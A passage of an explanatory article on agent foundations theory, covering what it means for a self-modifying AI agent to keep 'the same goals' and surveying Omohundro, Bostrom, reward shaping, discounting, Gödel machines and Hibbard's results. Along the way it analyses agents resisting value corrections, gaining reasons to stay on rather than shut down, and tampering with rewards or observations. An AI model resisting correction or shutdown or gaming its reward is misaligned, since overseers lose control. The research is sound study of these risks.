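# How agent foundations formalisms define keeping the same goals under self-modification

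## What it means for an agent to keep its goals

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses logic, probability and decision theory to study idealised decision-makers, or agents. An agent here is any system that picks actions according to how well it predicts they will achieve some goal. Researchers in the field often study self-modification, which includes what an agent would do if it could change its own program or hardware. They often claim that a capable agent would be willing to change almost anything about itself except its goals. Whether this claim holds depends on what counts as "the same goals" after the change, and the formal theories differ on that.

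### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument for the claim comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper Steve Omohundro presented in 2008. In the transcript of his presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that an agent has a strong reason to make its algorithms more efficient because it will benefit for its entire future. Mistakes can also be lasting. If a rewrite subtly alters the agent's goals, every later decision serves the altered goals, and the agent's whole future may go badly by the standards it had before the rewrite. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion.

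Suppose a machine values only diamonds and will make 1,000 of them if left alone. Someone offers to rewrite it so that it values only paperclips, after which it would make a million paperclips and no diamonds. The rewritten machine would score that future at a million, but the current machine makes the decision and counts only diamonds. It compares zero with 1,000 and declines. This argument requires the agent to foresee how the rewrite would change its later actions and to judge those actions by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems based on these conditions. Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep a goal at all.

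In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restates the argument under the name "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, since an agent will constantly replace subgoals as it learns which ones help it achieve its final goals. He also weakens the conclusion: an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, but other reasons can outweigh it.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list cases where an agent has reason to change its own goals. In Omohundro's first case, which is deliberately odd, the utility function rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the agent does best by overwriting that function. In the second, part of the utility function takes up a lot of memory and the agent expects never to need it, so the agent may do better by deleting that part. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent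 visibly adds to its goals a desire for revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off. This makes its threats credible, which may protect what it cared about before. Bostrom's list overlaps with this one and includes agents whose final goal is itself about having certain goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

### Expected utility, policy, prior and ontology

Omohundro's argument assumes a particular picture of how an agent decides. A utility function, *u*, assigns a number to each outcome, higher being better. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it weights each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

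EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

This sum is the action's expected utility. For example, a machine's *u* might be the number of diamonds. A plan that yields 40 diamonds for certain scores 40, and a plan that yields 100 with probability one half and otherwise none scores 50, so the machine chooses the second. Saying that it "wants" diamonds means that it takes whichever action scores highest.

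Omohundro argues that a self-improving agent would come to behave as if it maximised expected utility. He appeals to the expected utility theorem of economics, according to which an agent that does not behave this way is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel without ending up better off. A self-improving agent would look for all such weaknesses in itself and remove them if the repair took few enough resources. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Expected utility maximisation is therefore an idealisation that some agents would have reason to approach and others might not.

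A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might live through. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard learning algorithm follows one policy throughout, even though it responds differently to the same situation as it gains experience, because the policy already specifies how to respond to each course of experience. Self-modification in their sense replaces the whole policy.

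An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before observing anything. Its ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology might include pieces and squares, but not the wood they are made of.

### Changing oneself as building a successor

Most of the formal work treats self-modification as the current agent building a successor, which acts from then on. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action combines something the agent does to the world with a choice of the policy that will select its next action. An agent that does not modify itself chooses its current policy again.

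*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. Soares represents the world as a network of nodes that influence other nodes, and treats an agent as a node that turns inputs into outputs. An agent can construct a successor if one of the nodes it influences can itself become an agent. One worked example is Botworld, a toy world of robots on a grid. A robot's own state at the next moment is a node that the robot can program, and so is a new robot that it assembles. In both cases, the mathematical condition is that if the agent performs the action, the node will run the chosen program.

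Treating self-modification as building a successor ignores one difference. Someone who builds a new robot can still correct it afterwards, but a program that overwrites itself can't, because its successor has replaced it. The advantage of this treatment is that the same test applies to every case, namely whether the agent, judging by its current goals, would approve of letting the successor take over.

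### Four things "the same goals" might mean

Perhaps the most literal meaning is that the code stays the same. An agent keeps its goals if nobody has altered the file or formula that computes *u*.

A second possibility is that an agent keeps its goals if it ranks outcomes the same way. Two differently written utility functions can rank every possible future in the same order, and then it seems pedantic to say that they express different goals. Soares makes a related allowance for a successor whose internal architecture differs from its parent's, provided that the parent can prove, among other things, that the successor uses the same utility function.

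A third candidate is keeping the same behaviour, but behaviour constrains an agent's goals much less than one might expect. Everitt and colleagues show that, for agents that cannot modify themselves, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full marks whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and none otherwise. A machine that makes diamonds because it values diamonds will therefore always act like a machine that values doing exactly what a diamond-maker would do. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that accept updates, also relies on the difference between behaviour and goals when it compares agents that take the same actions, and so cause the same outcomes, "even if internally they have different goals". Conversely, two agents with the same utility function will act differently if one is the better planner.

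Finally, the goals might be the same if they are about the same thing in the world. The goal specification is what is written in the agent, such as code, a formula or a learning rule. The goal referent is the thing in the world that the specification is about. Omohundro illustrates the difference with a chess robot that has a register counting the games it has won. If the robot's utility function is to maximize the register's value, it can increment the register without playing chess. A utility function about games actually won does not have that flaw. As long as the register is accurate, an observer might not be able to tell a robot with one utility function from a robot with the other.

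### The diamond machine and its five changes

Theories are easier to compare when each is applied to the same agent facing the same offers. A suitable agent comes from Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, which poses the problem of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible. It measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and utility by the total time that carbon atoms spend in that condition. This goal is useful because it is precisely defined. If a problem arises even for an agent with this goal, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole explanation.

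So imagine a machine that wants as many diamonds as possible. Its program has a planner, a model of the world and a utility function *u* that counts diamond. Someone offers it five modifications:

1. **Faster planner.** A new search algorithm finds good plans sooner. The utility code stays as it was, byte for byte.
2. **Rescaled utility.** The function 2*u* + 3 replaces *u*.
3. **Added requirement.** The new function rewards diamonds, made quietly, so that noise counts against a plan.
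4. **New physics.** The machine adopts a better theory of matter in which "diamond" is not a basic term and neither is "carbon atom".
5. **Corrected target.** Evidence turns up that the designers meant something else. Say that they wanted gems for jewellers and wrote "diamond" as shorthand. The new function counts gems.

The four meanings already disagree about them:

| Change | Same code? | Same ranking? | Same behaviour? | Same thing in the world? |
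|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Utility code yes, whole program no | Yes | Not if it finds plans the old one missed | Yes |
| 2. Rescaled utility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Added requirement | No | No | Only where the best plan was quiet anyway | Partly |
| 4. New physics | Optional | Unclear until someone translates *u* | Depends on the translation | Only if the translation is right |
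| 5. Corrected target | No | No | No | Disputed |

Change 2 looks like the easiest case. The two earlier plans, which scored 40 and 50, now score 83 and 103, and the machine still gambles. This counts as a difference only under a strict reading of "same code".

Change 1 is hard to judge by behaviour. Some speed-ups only let the machine make the same choices sooner. But a planner that searches deeper will sometimes find a mine that the old one overlooked, and the machine will go there. Hardly anyone would say that its goals had changed, which suggests that behaviour, taken literally, is a poor test. One could ask instead whether the new behaviour is better by the old utility function, but that uses the ranking to judge the behaviour.

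The added requirement changes the machine's ranking, since the old function prefers 1,000 diamonds made noisily to 900 made in silence and the new one may not. The machine might still accept the requirement if the owner of the only carbon supply can inspect its code and sells only to quiet neighbours, because accepting may then produce more diamonds than refusing. This is a peaceful version of the revenge case. In the storage exception, if the machine deletes a clause about diamonds in conditions that never occur, its code changes and so does its ranking of some imaginary futures, but its actions never change. The machine has therefore kept its goals in the behavioural sense, so under that meaning Omohundro's second exception is not an exception.

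In change 4, the agent can't keep both its utility function's code and what that code refers to. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their machine represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6, and its utility function measures diamond by counting type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. When the machine learns nuclear physics, its best model of the world contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) describes the general problem, in which the utility function is defined on the states of an old ontology while the agent now believes a new one. If the machine leaves the code unchanged, the code no longer identifies diamonds. To keep making what people call diamonds, the machine has to replace "type 6" in the code with "nucleus containing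 six protons".

Rewriting the utility function also requires deciding whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, which nobody has done. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written it. Under Omohundro's argument, the machine judges a rewrite by its current utility function, which assigns no value to six-proton nuclei. The argument therefore gives the machine a reason to keep the specification as written, but no reason to change it so that it still refers to diamond.

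The diamond machine should refuse change 5 by the same reasoning it used to refuse the paperclips, since a world full of gems may contain very little diamond. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) treats this as normal, arguing that agents with most kinds of values would act to prevent any further update to those values. Starting the agent with no values does not help, because it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learn. But if the machine's goal was always whatever its designers meant, then change 5 leaves the goal the same, and the word "diamond" in the code was an error about it. The table lists the change as "disputed" because whether it alters the goal depends on what gives the code its meaning, which evidence about the designers cannot settle.

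### An agent at a moment and an agent over time

The discussion so far has assumed that the same machine exists before and after a modification, and either keeps its goals or does not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "agent". An agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision. An agent-over-time is a collection of agent-moments that someone groups as one identity. Only agent-moments make choices. Strictly speaking, the diamond machine at noon decides what the machine at one minute past noon will be like, rather than keeping its goals.

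We treat someone as the same person over time mostly because of their body and memories. Bostrom doubts that these criteria would work for software, which can copy itself, switch hardware and swap memories. He suggests that for some purposes final values would be a better guide to which process continues which. On that view, a copy of the diamond machine in another building, still running *u*, continues the original machine, while the gem-counting program on the original hardware does not. But if having the same goals is what makes a later process the same agent, then "agents keep their goals" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

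*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that a system can retain its values only if something persists while its features drift. For ordinary software, people supply that from outside, with version control and deployment records. A system that can edit its own evaluators and its model of itself can also edit the tests anyone would use to recognise its later states as continuations of the earlier ones. Perrier concludes that identity then holds only relative to whatever structure an observer chooses to treat as fixed. This is less of a problem for the mathematical models, since the modeller fixes the structure at the start, usually as a sequence of time steps. However, the model cannot then be evidence that the modeller chose the correct structure.

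Demski and colleagues offer a partial answer by defining trust between agent-moments. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two need not belong to the same agent-over-time, so a human can trust an AI system in this sense, and an AI system can trust a human. Trust is also relative to a list of possible modifications. If the diamond machine is offered only changes 3 and 5, and no carbon seller is involved, it will leave its successor unchanged. If the list also includes the faster planner, the machine will want to modify its successor, even though its goals are not in danger. A test of whether a property lasts must include changes that would violate that property, so the test first requires specifying which property "the same goals" refers to. If it is the exact code, the list should include the rescaled utility, which the machine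 has no reason to want or avoid. If it is the ranking of outcomes, the list should exclude the rescaled utility, because rescaling does not change the ranking.

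## When two utility functions express the same goal

Replacing *u* with 2*u* + 3 did not affect the diamond machine's choices, so it seemed natural to say that the goal had stayed the same. A theory of goal preservation needs a general rule for such cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to make one. One chooses something that can be calculated from a utility function, such as the set of best policies, and treats two functions as equivalent if the result is the same for both. The paper studies reward learning, where a program tries to infer what someone wants from that person's behaviour or comparisons, and it proves how much each kind of evidence leaves undetermined. The same results show how far an agent could rewrite its own utility function before a given kind of evidence revealed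 the difference.

### Rescaling

Suppose the thing to preserve is the agent's preferences among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that these preferences fix a utility function except for its zero point and its unit. The changes that remain are the positive affine transformations:

u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0

Every expected utility changes in the same way, to a·EU + b, so whichever gamble scored higher before still does.

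No other change works because, once the utilities of zero and 100 diamonds are chosen, the machine's preferences fix all the others. Suppose zero diamonds have a utility of 0 and 100 diamonds have a utility of 1. If the machine is indifferent between 40 diamonds for certain and a 40% chance of 100 (otherwise none), then 40 diamonds must have a utility of 0.4. The same method gives the utility of every other outcome, much as choosing the numbers for water's freezing and boiling points fixes the rest of the Celsius or Fahrenheit scale.

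Two utility functions express the same goal only if they rank gambles the same way, as well as outcomes. The square root of the number of diamonds puts all outcomes in the same order as the number itself, but it changes which gambles the machine accepts. The machine used to prefer an even chance of 100 diamonds (worth 50) to 40 for certain. Under the square root, the gamble is worth 5 and the certain 40 is worth about 6.3, so the machine now chooses the 40.

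Rescaling changes the size of the numbers, which matters once another term is added to them. If that term subtracts one point per unit of noise, noise counts half as much against 2*u* + 3 as against *u*. It also matters whether the constant is added once or repeatedly. Suppose the machine can make 10 diamonds in a day and shut down, or run for 100 days and make 5. Adding 3 to the total gives 13 for shutting down and 8 for running, which leaves the first option ahead. Adding 3 for each day gives 13 and 305, so the machine now has a reason to stay on.

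### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Many formal models score an agent step by step. In a Markov decision process, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for the step. It maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

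Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged. Programmers often add rewards to speed up learning, but these can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a programmer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever and gain a point each time. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, in which their learning agent, rewarded for driving towards a goal, drove in circles around its starting point.

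The solution is to take back on the way out whatever the agent received on the way in. Give each state a potential, Φ(s), and add the difference:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's route and no discounting, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back costs 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the programmer changed the rewards. In a discounted model that runs forever, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

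Suppose someone shapes the diamond machine's reward with a potential of 5 whenever there is carbon in its press. The machine's best policy from each starting state stays the same, so if best policies are what count, it hasn't come to value a loaded press for its own sake, though a programmer reading the code might conclude that it has. The standard for gambles is stricter. If the press is loaded in some starting states and empty in others, the shaping changes how the machine would rank lotteries over different starts. According to Skalse and colleagues, shaping is guaranteed to preserve preferences among lotteries over whole histories only if the potential is equal in all the starting states.

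Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may produce a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues consider what happens when the environment is fixed, and find that a much larger class of changes preserves the optimal policies. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

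for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best total that the agent can expect from s under the new reward. The condition makes the old best actions the new best actions, and it puts no limit on how the new reward ranks the rest.

Requiring only the same optimal policy lets very different utility functions count as the same goal. Suppose three mines would yield 100, 90 and 0 diamonds. A function that scores them 100, 0 and 90 still makes going to the first mine the best policy, but if that mine floods, a machine with the new function will go to the mine with no diamonds. The added requirement has a similar problem. As long as the best plans in every state are quiet, a penalty for noise doesn't change the optimal policies, so change 3 counts as keeping the goal. If a faster planner then discovers a noisy method that yields far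 more diamonds, the two functions will no longer have the same optimal policies.

The trouble can get worse when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the press produces diamond half the time and graphite half the time, and the machine gets 10 points for diamond and none for graphite. Its expected reward for using the press is 5. It would also be 5 if the machine got 10 points for graphite and none for diamond, and as long as the odds stay even, the two reward functions assign the same value to every policy. But if an improved press makes diamond 90% of the time, using it is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so a machine with the second function would prefer the old press.

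Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two environments give the same actions different odds, two rewards can agree on the expected value of every action in one environment and differ by any amount in the other. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as the reward for making diamond does. This matters for self-modification because better planners and better presses are the sort of thing an agent would install. Two utility functions can therefore share an optimal policy in today's environment without expressing the same goal. Preferences over gambles are a better test, because they include a comparison between certain diamond and certain graphite even if no available press can offer it.

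### Changing probability and utility together

The comparisons so far took the agent's probabilities as given. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which the agent simply prefers some events to others, and a theorist has to work out both its probabilities and its utilities from those preferences. The central condition, as Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, put it in a talk, is that preferences "average". If the agent prefers A to B and the two cannot both happen, then "A or B" falls somewhere between them. In numbers, with P for probability and V for the value of an event:

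V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The surprise is that the preferences do not settle P and V separately. One can replace both at once:

P′(E) = P(E) · (cV(E) + d)

V′(E) = (aV(E) + b) / (cV(E) + d)

The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, and cV(E) + d must be positive for every event E with nonzero probability. Then V′ increases with V, so both rank events in the same order. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives ordinary rescaling.

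For example, suppose two worlds each have probability 1/2, with utilities 1 and −1. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The good world's probability becomes 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, and its utility becomes 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. The bad world's probability becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its utility becomes −1 ÷ 1/2 = −2. The expected utility over both worlds is still 0, since 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 2 = 0. The agent now looks more optimistic and more averse to the bad world, but its preferences are exactly the same.

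Demski explains this with a picture in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each event is drawn as an arrow whose horizontal length is P and whose height is P × V, so the event's value is the slope of its arrow. Rotating or slanting the whole picture changes the slopes but keeps their order, as long as no arrow swings past the vertical.

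Demski's example shows how strange the results can be. A traveller can go left or right and does not know which of two equally likely worlds is real. In L-world, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In R-world, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. The traveller also gives even odds to each path. Applying the transformation from the previous example gives these numbers:

| Event | Old P | Old V | New P | New V |
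|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, go left | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| L-world, go right | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| R-world, go left | 1/4 | −0.5 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| R-world, go right | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/16 | 0.4 |

Going left is still better, at 2/9 against −2/7. But the path used to carry no information about the world, and now a traveller who goes left is in L-world with probability 2/3. Turning left seems to be evidence about a fact settled before the traveller arrived.

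One reader of the post objected that this can't be right, since choices don't correlate with hidden facts in that way. Demski agreed that it is peculiar, but considered it a counterintuitive consequence of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Other axioms, such as Leonard Savage's, rule the transformation out, but Demski regards this as cheating. Another reader pointed out that a traveller who believes the world is independent of the path thereby rules out the new probabilities. That seems correct, but it requires preserving a belief as well as the preferences.

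Only rescaling is possible if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, because cV + d will then be negative somewhere unless c = 0. A count of diamonds can't go below zero, so it allows other transformations too. One of Demski's readers worked out an example for money that can be adapted to diamonds. If M is the number of diamonds, a machine with utility M behaves like one with utility M/(1 + M), which never reaches 1, provided the second machine also multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 + M. The second machine's utility function makes it look much more cautious, but this is exactly offset by the relatively higher probabilities it assigns to outcomes with more diamonds.

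An agent building a successor has to pass on its probabilities along with its utility function. Suppose the agent with the two worlds also has a third option worth −0.4, which it likes less than the uncertain prospect worth 0. On the new scale, the third option is worth −0.5. If the successor gets the new utilities but keeps the old probabilities, it values the uncertain prospect at −2/3 and takes the third option. With the new probabilities, it would have kept its parent's preference. A theory that requires the successor to have "the same utility function" therefore has to specify the prior as well, because the utilities alone don't determine what the successor prefers.

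### Goals that mention "now"

All of these comparisons assume that an outcome gets the same number no matter who evaluates it or when. Some goals contain words like "now" and "me", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when, so copying those words into a successor can change what the goal is about.

Suppose the diamond machine discounts delayed deliveries, multiplying the value of a delivery t days away by 1/(1 + t). It has to choose between 10 diamonds on day 10 and 15 on day 12. On day 0, the earlier delivery is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the later one 15/13, or about 1.15, so the machine plans to wait for the 15. On day 10, the earlier delivery is worth 10 and the later one 15/3, or 5, so it takes the 10. Its preference reverses after day 7, when the two deliveries are tied, without any change to its code or any new information.

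Economists have known about this problem since at least 1955, when Strotz published *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He pointed out that he might give special weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because the date is a certain distance away or because it is his birthday. Only the weight from distance changes as the day approaches. Strotz showed that if a person discounts by distance, their plans survive reconsideration in general only when the discount rate is constant, so that each extra day of waiting reduces the value by the same fraction.

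Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, generalised this to agents whose way of discounting can change with age. They let d_t^k be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. The agent never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when

d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for every t ≥ k

In other words, the agent's later weights must equal its original weights multiplied by some positive number α_k. This is affine equivalence applied to the same agent at different times. With weights of 0.9^t, the delivery on day 12 is worth 1.215 times as much as the one on day 10, whether the machine compares them on day 0 or on day 10. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the weight for day 12 is 11/13 of the weight for day 10 when the machine compares them on day 0, but only 1/3 of it on day 10.

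So "the same discounting" could mean either the same code, which counts t from the current day, or the same weight for each date, so that day 10 keeps 1/11 and day 12 keeps 1/13 as those days approach. On day 0, the machine prefers a successor with the fixed weights, which will end up with 15 diamonds, to one with the same code, which will end up with 10, because it values these outcomes at 1.15 and 0.91. Omohundro's argument for protecting one's goals therefore gives the machine a reason to rewrite its discounting code. But if it waits until day 8, when it values the earlier delivery at 3.33 and the later one at 3, the rewrite will lock in a preference for the earlier one.

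Strotz called this sort of rewrite precommitment, and his paper's epigraph is about Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. For people who cannot bind themselves, he proposed "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. An agent that does neither can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, and slightly more at each step after that. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that when the weights barely change from one step to the next, the agent loses correspondingly little by its original standards, so rounding errors in the code are not a serious threat.

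An agent's behaviour does not always reveal which kind of discounting it uses. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* finds that a household that discounts consistently can make the same saving decisions as one that does not, when each has a fixed stream of income. Only hypothetical choices between consumption streams that diverge in the future would reveal the difference.

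Strotz thought the conflict was more than a planning problem. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that one could say whose preferences should count. This is a difficulty for an outsider who wants to say which successor kept the goal, but not for the machine on day 0, which decides by its own weights.

### Goals that mention "me"

Selfish goals have the same structure, with persons in place of dates. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis argued that some beliefs and desires are not about what the world is like. He imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, yet neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that the object of a belief or desire is a property that the thinker ascribes to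 himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He called such attitudes *de se*, meaning "about oneself". Ordinary beliefs about the world are a special case, because believing that manna exists means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world with manna.

Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many diamonds as possible in its own vault, and someone copies it into a second machine with a second vault. On Lewis's account, the two machines have the same goal, since each aims to have the property of owning a full vault, but they will compete for carbon. If the goal is instead that the first machine's vault be full, the copy will work to fill the original's vault. To give the copy this goal, the programmer must replace "my vault" with a description of that particular vault. The copy can be said to keep the goal in both cases, but the results for the original are very different.

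Lewis's account fits some desires better than others. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that people have preferences about outcomes in which they do not exist, and that these preferences help explain what they do. A machine could likewise prefer that diamonds exist even if nobody had ever built it. That preference is hard to express as a property the machine would have, since the machine does not exist in that outcome.

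Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, lists three ways to design a selfish agent. One is to base its utility on what it perceives. Another is to give it a fixed utility function over the world that includes a detailed description of the agent. The third is to have it start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

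Dai argues that only the agent with the fixed description would be content to stay as it is. In the comments on the post, he describes an agent of the perceiving kind that is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent would prefer that this future self choose the 2 units. Afterwards, that copy will take the 1 unit because it feels only its own pleasure. The original therefore has a reason to turn itself into another kind of agent before it is copied.

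It is less obvious what an agent whose values narrow with each observation should turn into. It could freeze its current values by writing a fixed description of the person it now cares about. Dai notes that a human might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and return to earlier values. Returning to the values held before the first observation would remove all selfishness. The discounting machine faced a similar choice of date, which also determined what it preserved.

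A commenter on Dai's post compares "self" to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its storage to look. The number still leads to the same data if the whole computer is moved, but not if the number is copied to another computer. An agent that upgrades its planner in place is like the moved computer, and an agent that builds a successor elsewhere is like the copied number. The formal models treat both as building a successor. This is convenient for most goals, but it hides the difference between the two cases, which matters for goals that refer to "self".

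### What no comparison of functions can settle

Once a goal contains no "me" or "now", an equivalence can compare two versions of it exactly, but only if both are functions of the same outcomes, which someone has to specify first. Suppose two machines run identical code that maximises the number on a counter. A technician has connected one machine's counter to a diamond detector and the other's to a detector for cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond. The two utility functions are identical symbol for symbol, so they pass every test in this section. But if neither machine learns to tamper with its counter, the first will fill the world with diamonds and the second with cubic zirconia. No calculation on the functions can detect this difference, because it comes from the wiring.

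Under the new physics, the two utility functions can't be compared until someone translates the old *u* into the terms of the new theory. With the corrected target, they can be compared, and their values differ. Counting gems is not a rescaling of counting diamonds, and no potential will turn one into the other, so every equivalence above classifies change 5 as a new goal. This classification assumes that the old function was the goal and not a mistaken attempt to write it down, and comparing the two functions can't establish that.

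## Agents that protect their utility function

Omohundro argues that an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already made this the central rule in a design for a program that rewrites itself. Later researchers studied the same idea in simpler, idealised agents, and their theorems show what can go wrong when an agent doesn't foresee the effects of a change or doesn't judge them by its current utility function.

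### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, so wasted computing time lowers *u*.

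The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove a theorem about each of them:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current program at time t)

The machine installs a change once it proves that doing so has higher utility than not doing so. It doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, even if the exact gain is unknown.

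The machine takes the first rewrite that passes, but the test already accounts for better ones it might find later. If the machine kept running its current program, it would also keep searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find. If waiting were the better choice, the theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it unless something were wrong with its axioms. The left-hand side likewise covers everything the new program will go on to do, including further rewrites.

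This design gives the utility function no special protection. Schmidhuber allows the machine to replace *u*, and even the kind of theorem it has to prove, as long as the replacements are provably better according to the old versions. If the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action forever, it may delete its proof searcher. A machine built this way to make diamonds would refuse to switch its goal to making paperclips simply because there is no valid proof that the change would lead to more diamonds.

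Because the machine requires proof, it also has to ignore some rewrites that would be real improvements, even if it has unlimited computing power. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Another difficulty arises when a machine reasons about itself or about a successor that also relies on proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little power can't approve obviously good ones.

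### Hibbard's Proposition 4

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published a model of self-modification that uses expected value instead of proof. As Hibbard (2012) describes it in *Model-based Utility Functions*, their agent can change its program but not the hardware that runs it, and at each step it picks the next program with the highest expected value.

In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code as well. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", a device that alters its observations before they reach it. They concluded that a reward-seeking agent will, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. If an agent can show itself any reward it likes, the main remaining threat to its reward is a change to its program. Such an agent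 keeps its goals in the literal sense that its code stays unchanged, but its rewards no longer measure anything its designers cared about.

Hibbard proved a result about agents whose code the environment can't touch. In this model, a policy π takes the history so far, *h*, and returns two things, an action a′ and the policy π′ that will take over afterwards. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

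where γ is the discount rate, ha′ is the history with the new action added, and the agent averages the last term over the observations that might follow. The agent's own policy, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value. If several are equally good and π* is one of the possible successors, it picks π*.

Proposition 4 is that π* always chooses itself as its successor. Besides the tie-breaking rule, Hibbard assumes that the discount rate is constant and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* chooses a different policy, π′, as its successor. Because π* changes policy only for a strict improvement, π′ must have a higher value than π* after the same action. Each value is an average over possible observations, so π′ must have a higher value after at least one of them. But π* responds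 to that observation by choosing the best available action and successor, so no policy can have a higher value than π* at that point.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will not change its utility function or its discounting. It can change how it predicts, but it can't use its current predictions to find out that another way of predicting would be more accurate, because it would expect those predictions to come true. It has to learn this from its past observations, and Hibbard's model includes this kind of learning from the start. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposition, adds that a designer can still build changes of utility function into an agent's definition, since the result concerns only the changes an agent chooses.

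Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Other optimal policies might, and an agent with a different tie-breaking rule might follow one of them. Hibbard's statement would hold even for an agent that didn't understand what self-modification does.

### Three ways to value a change

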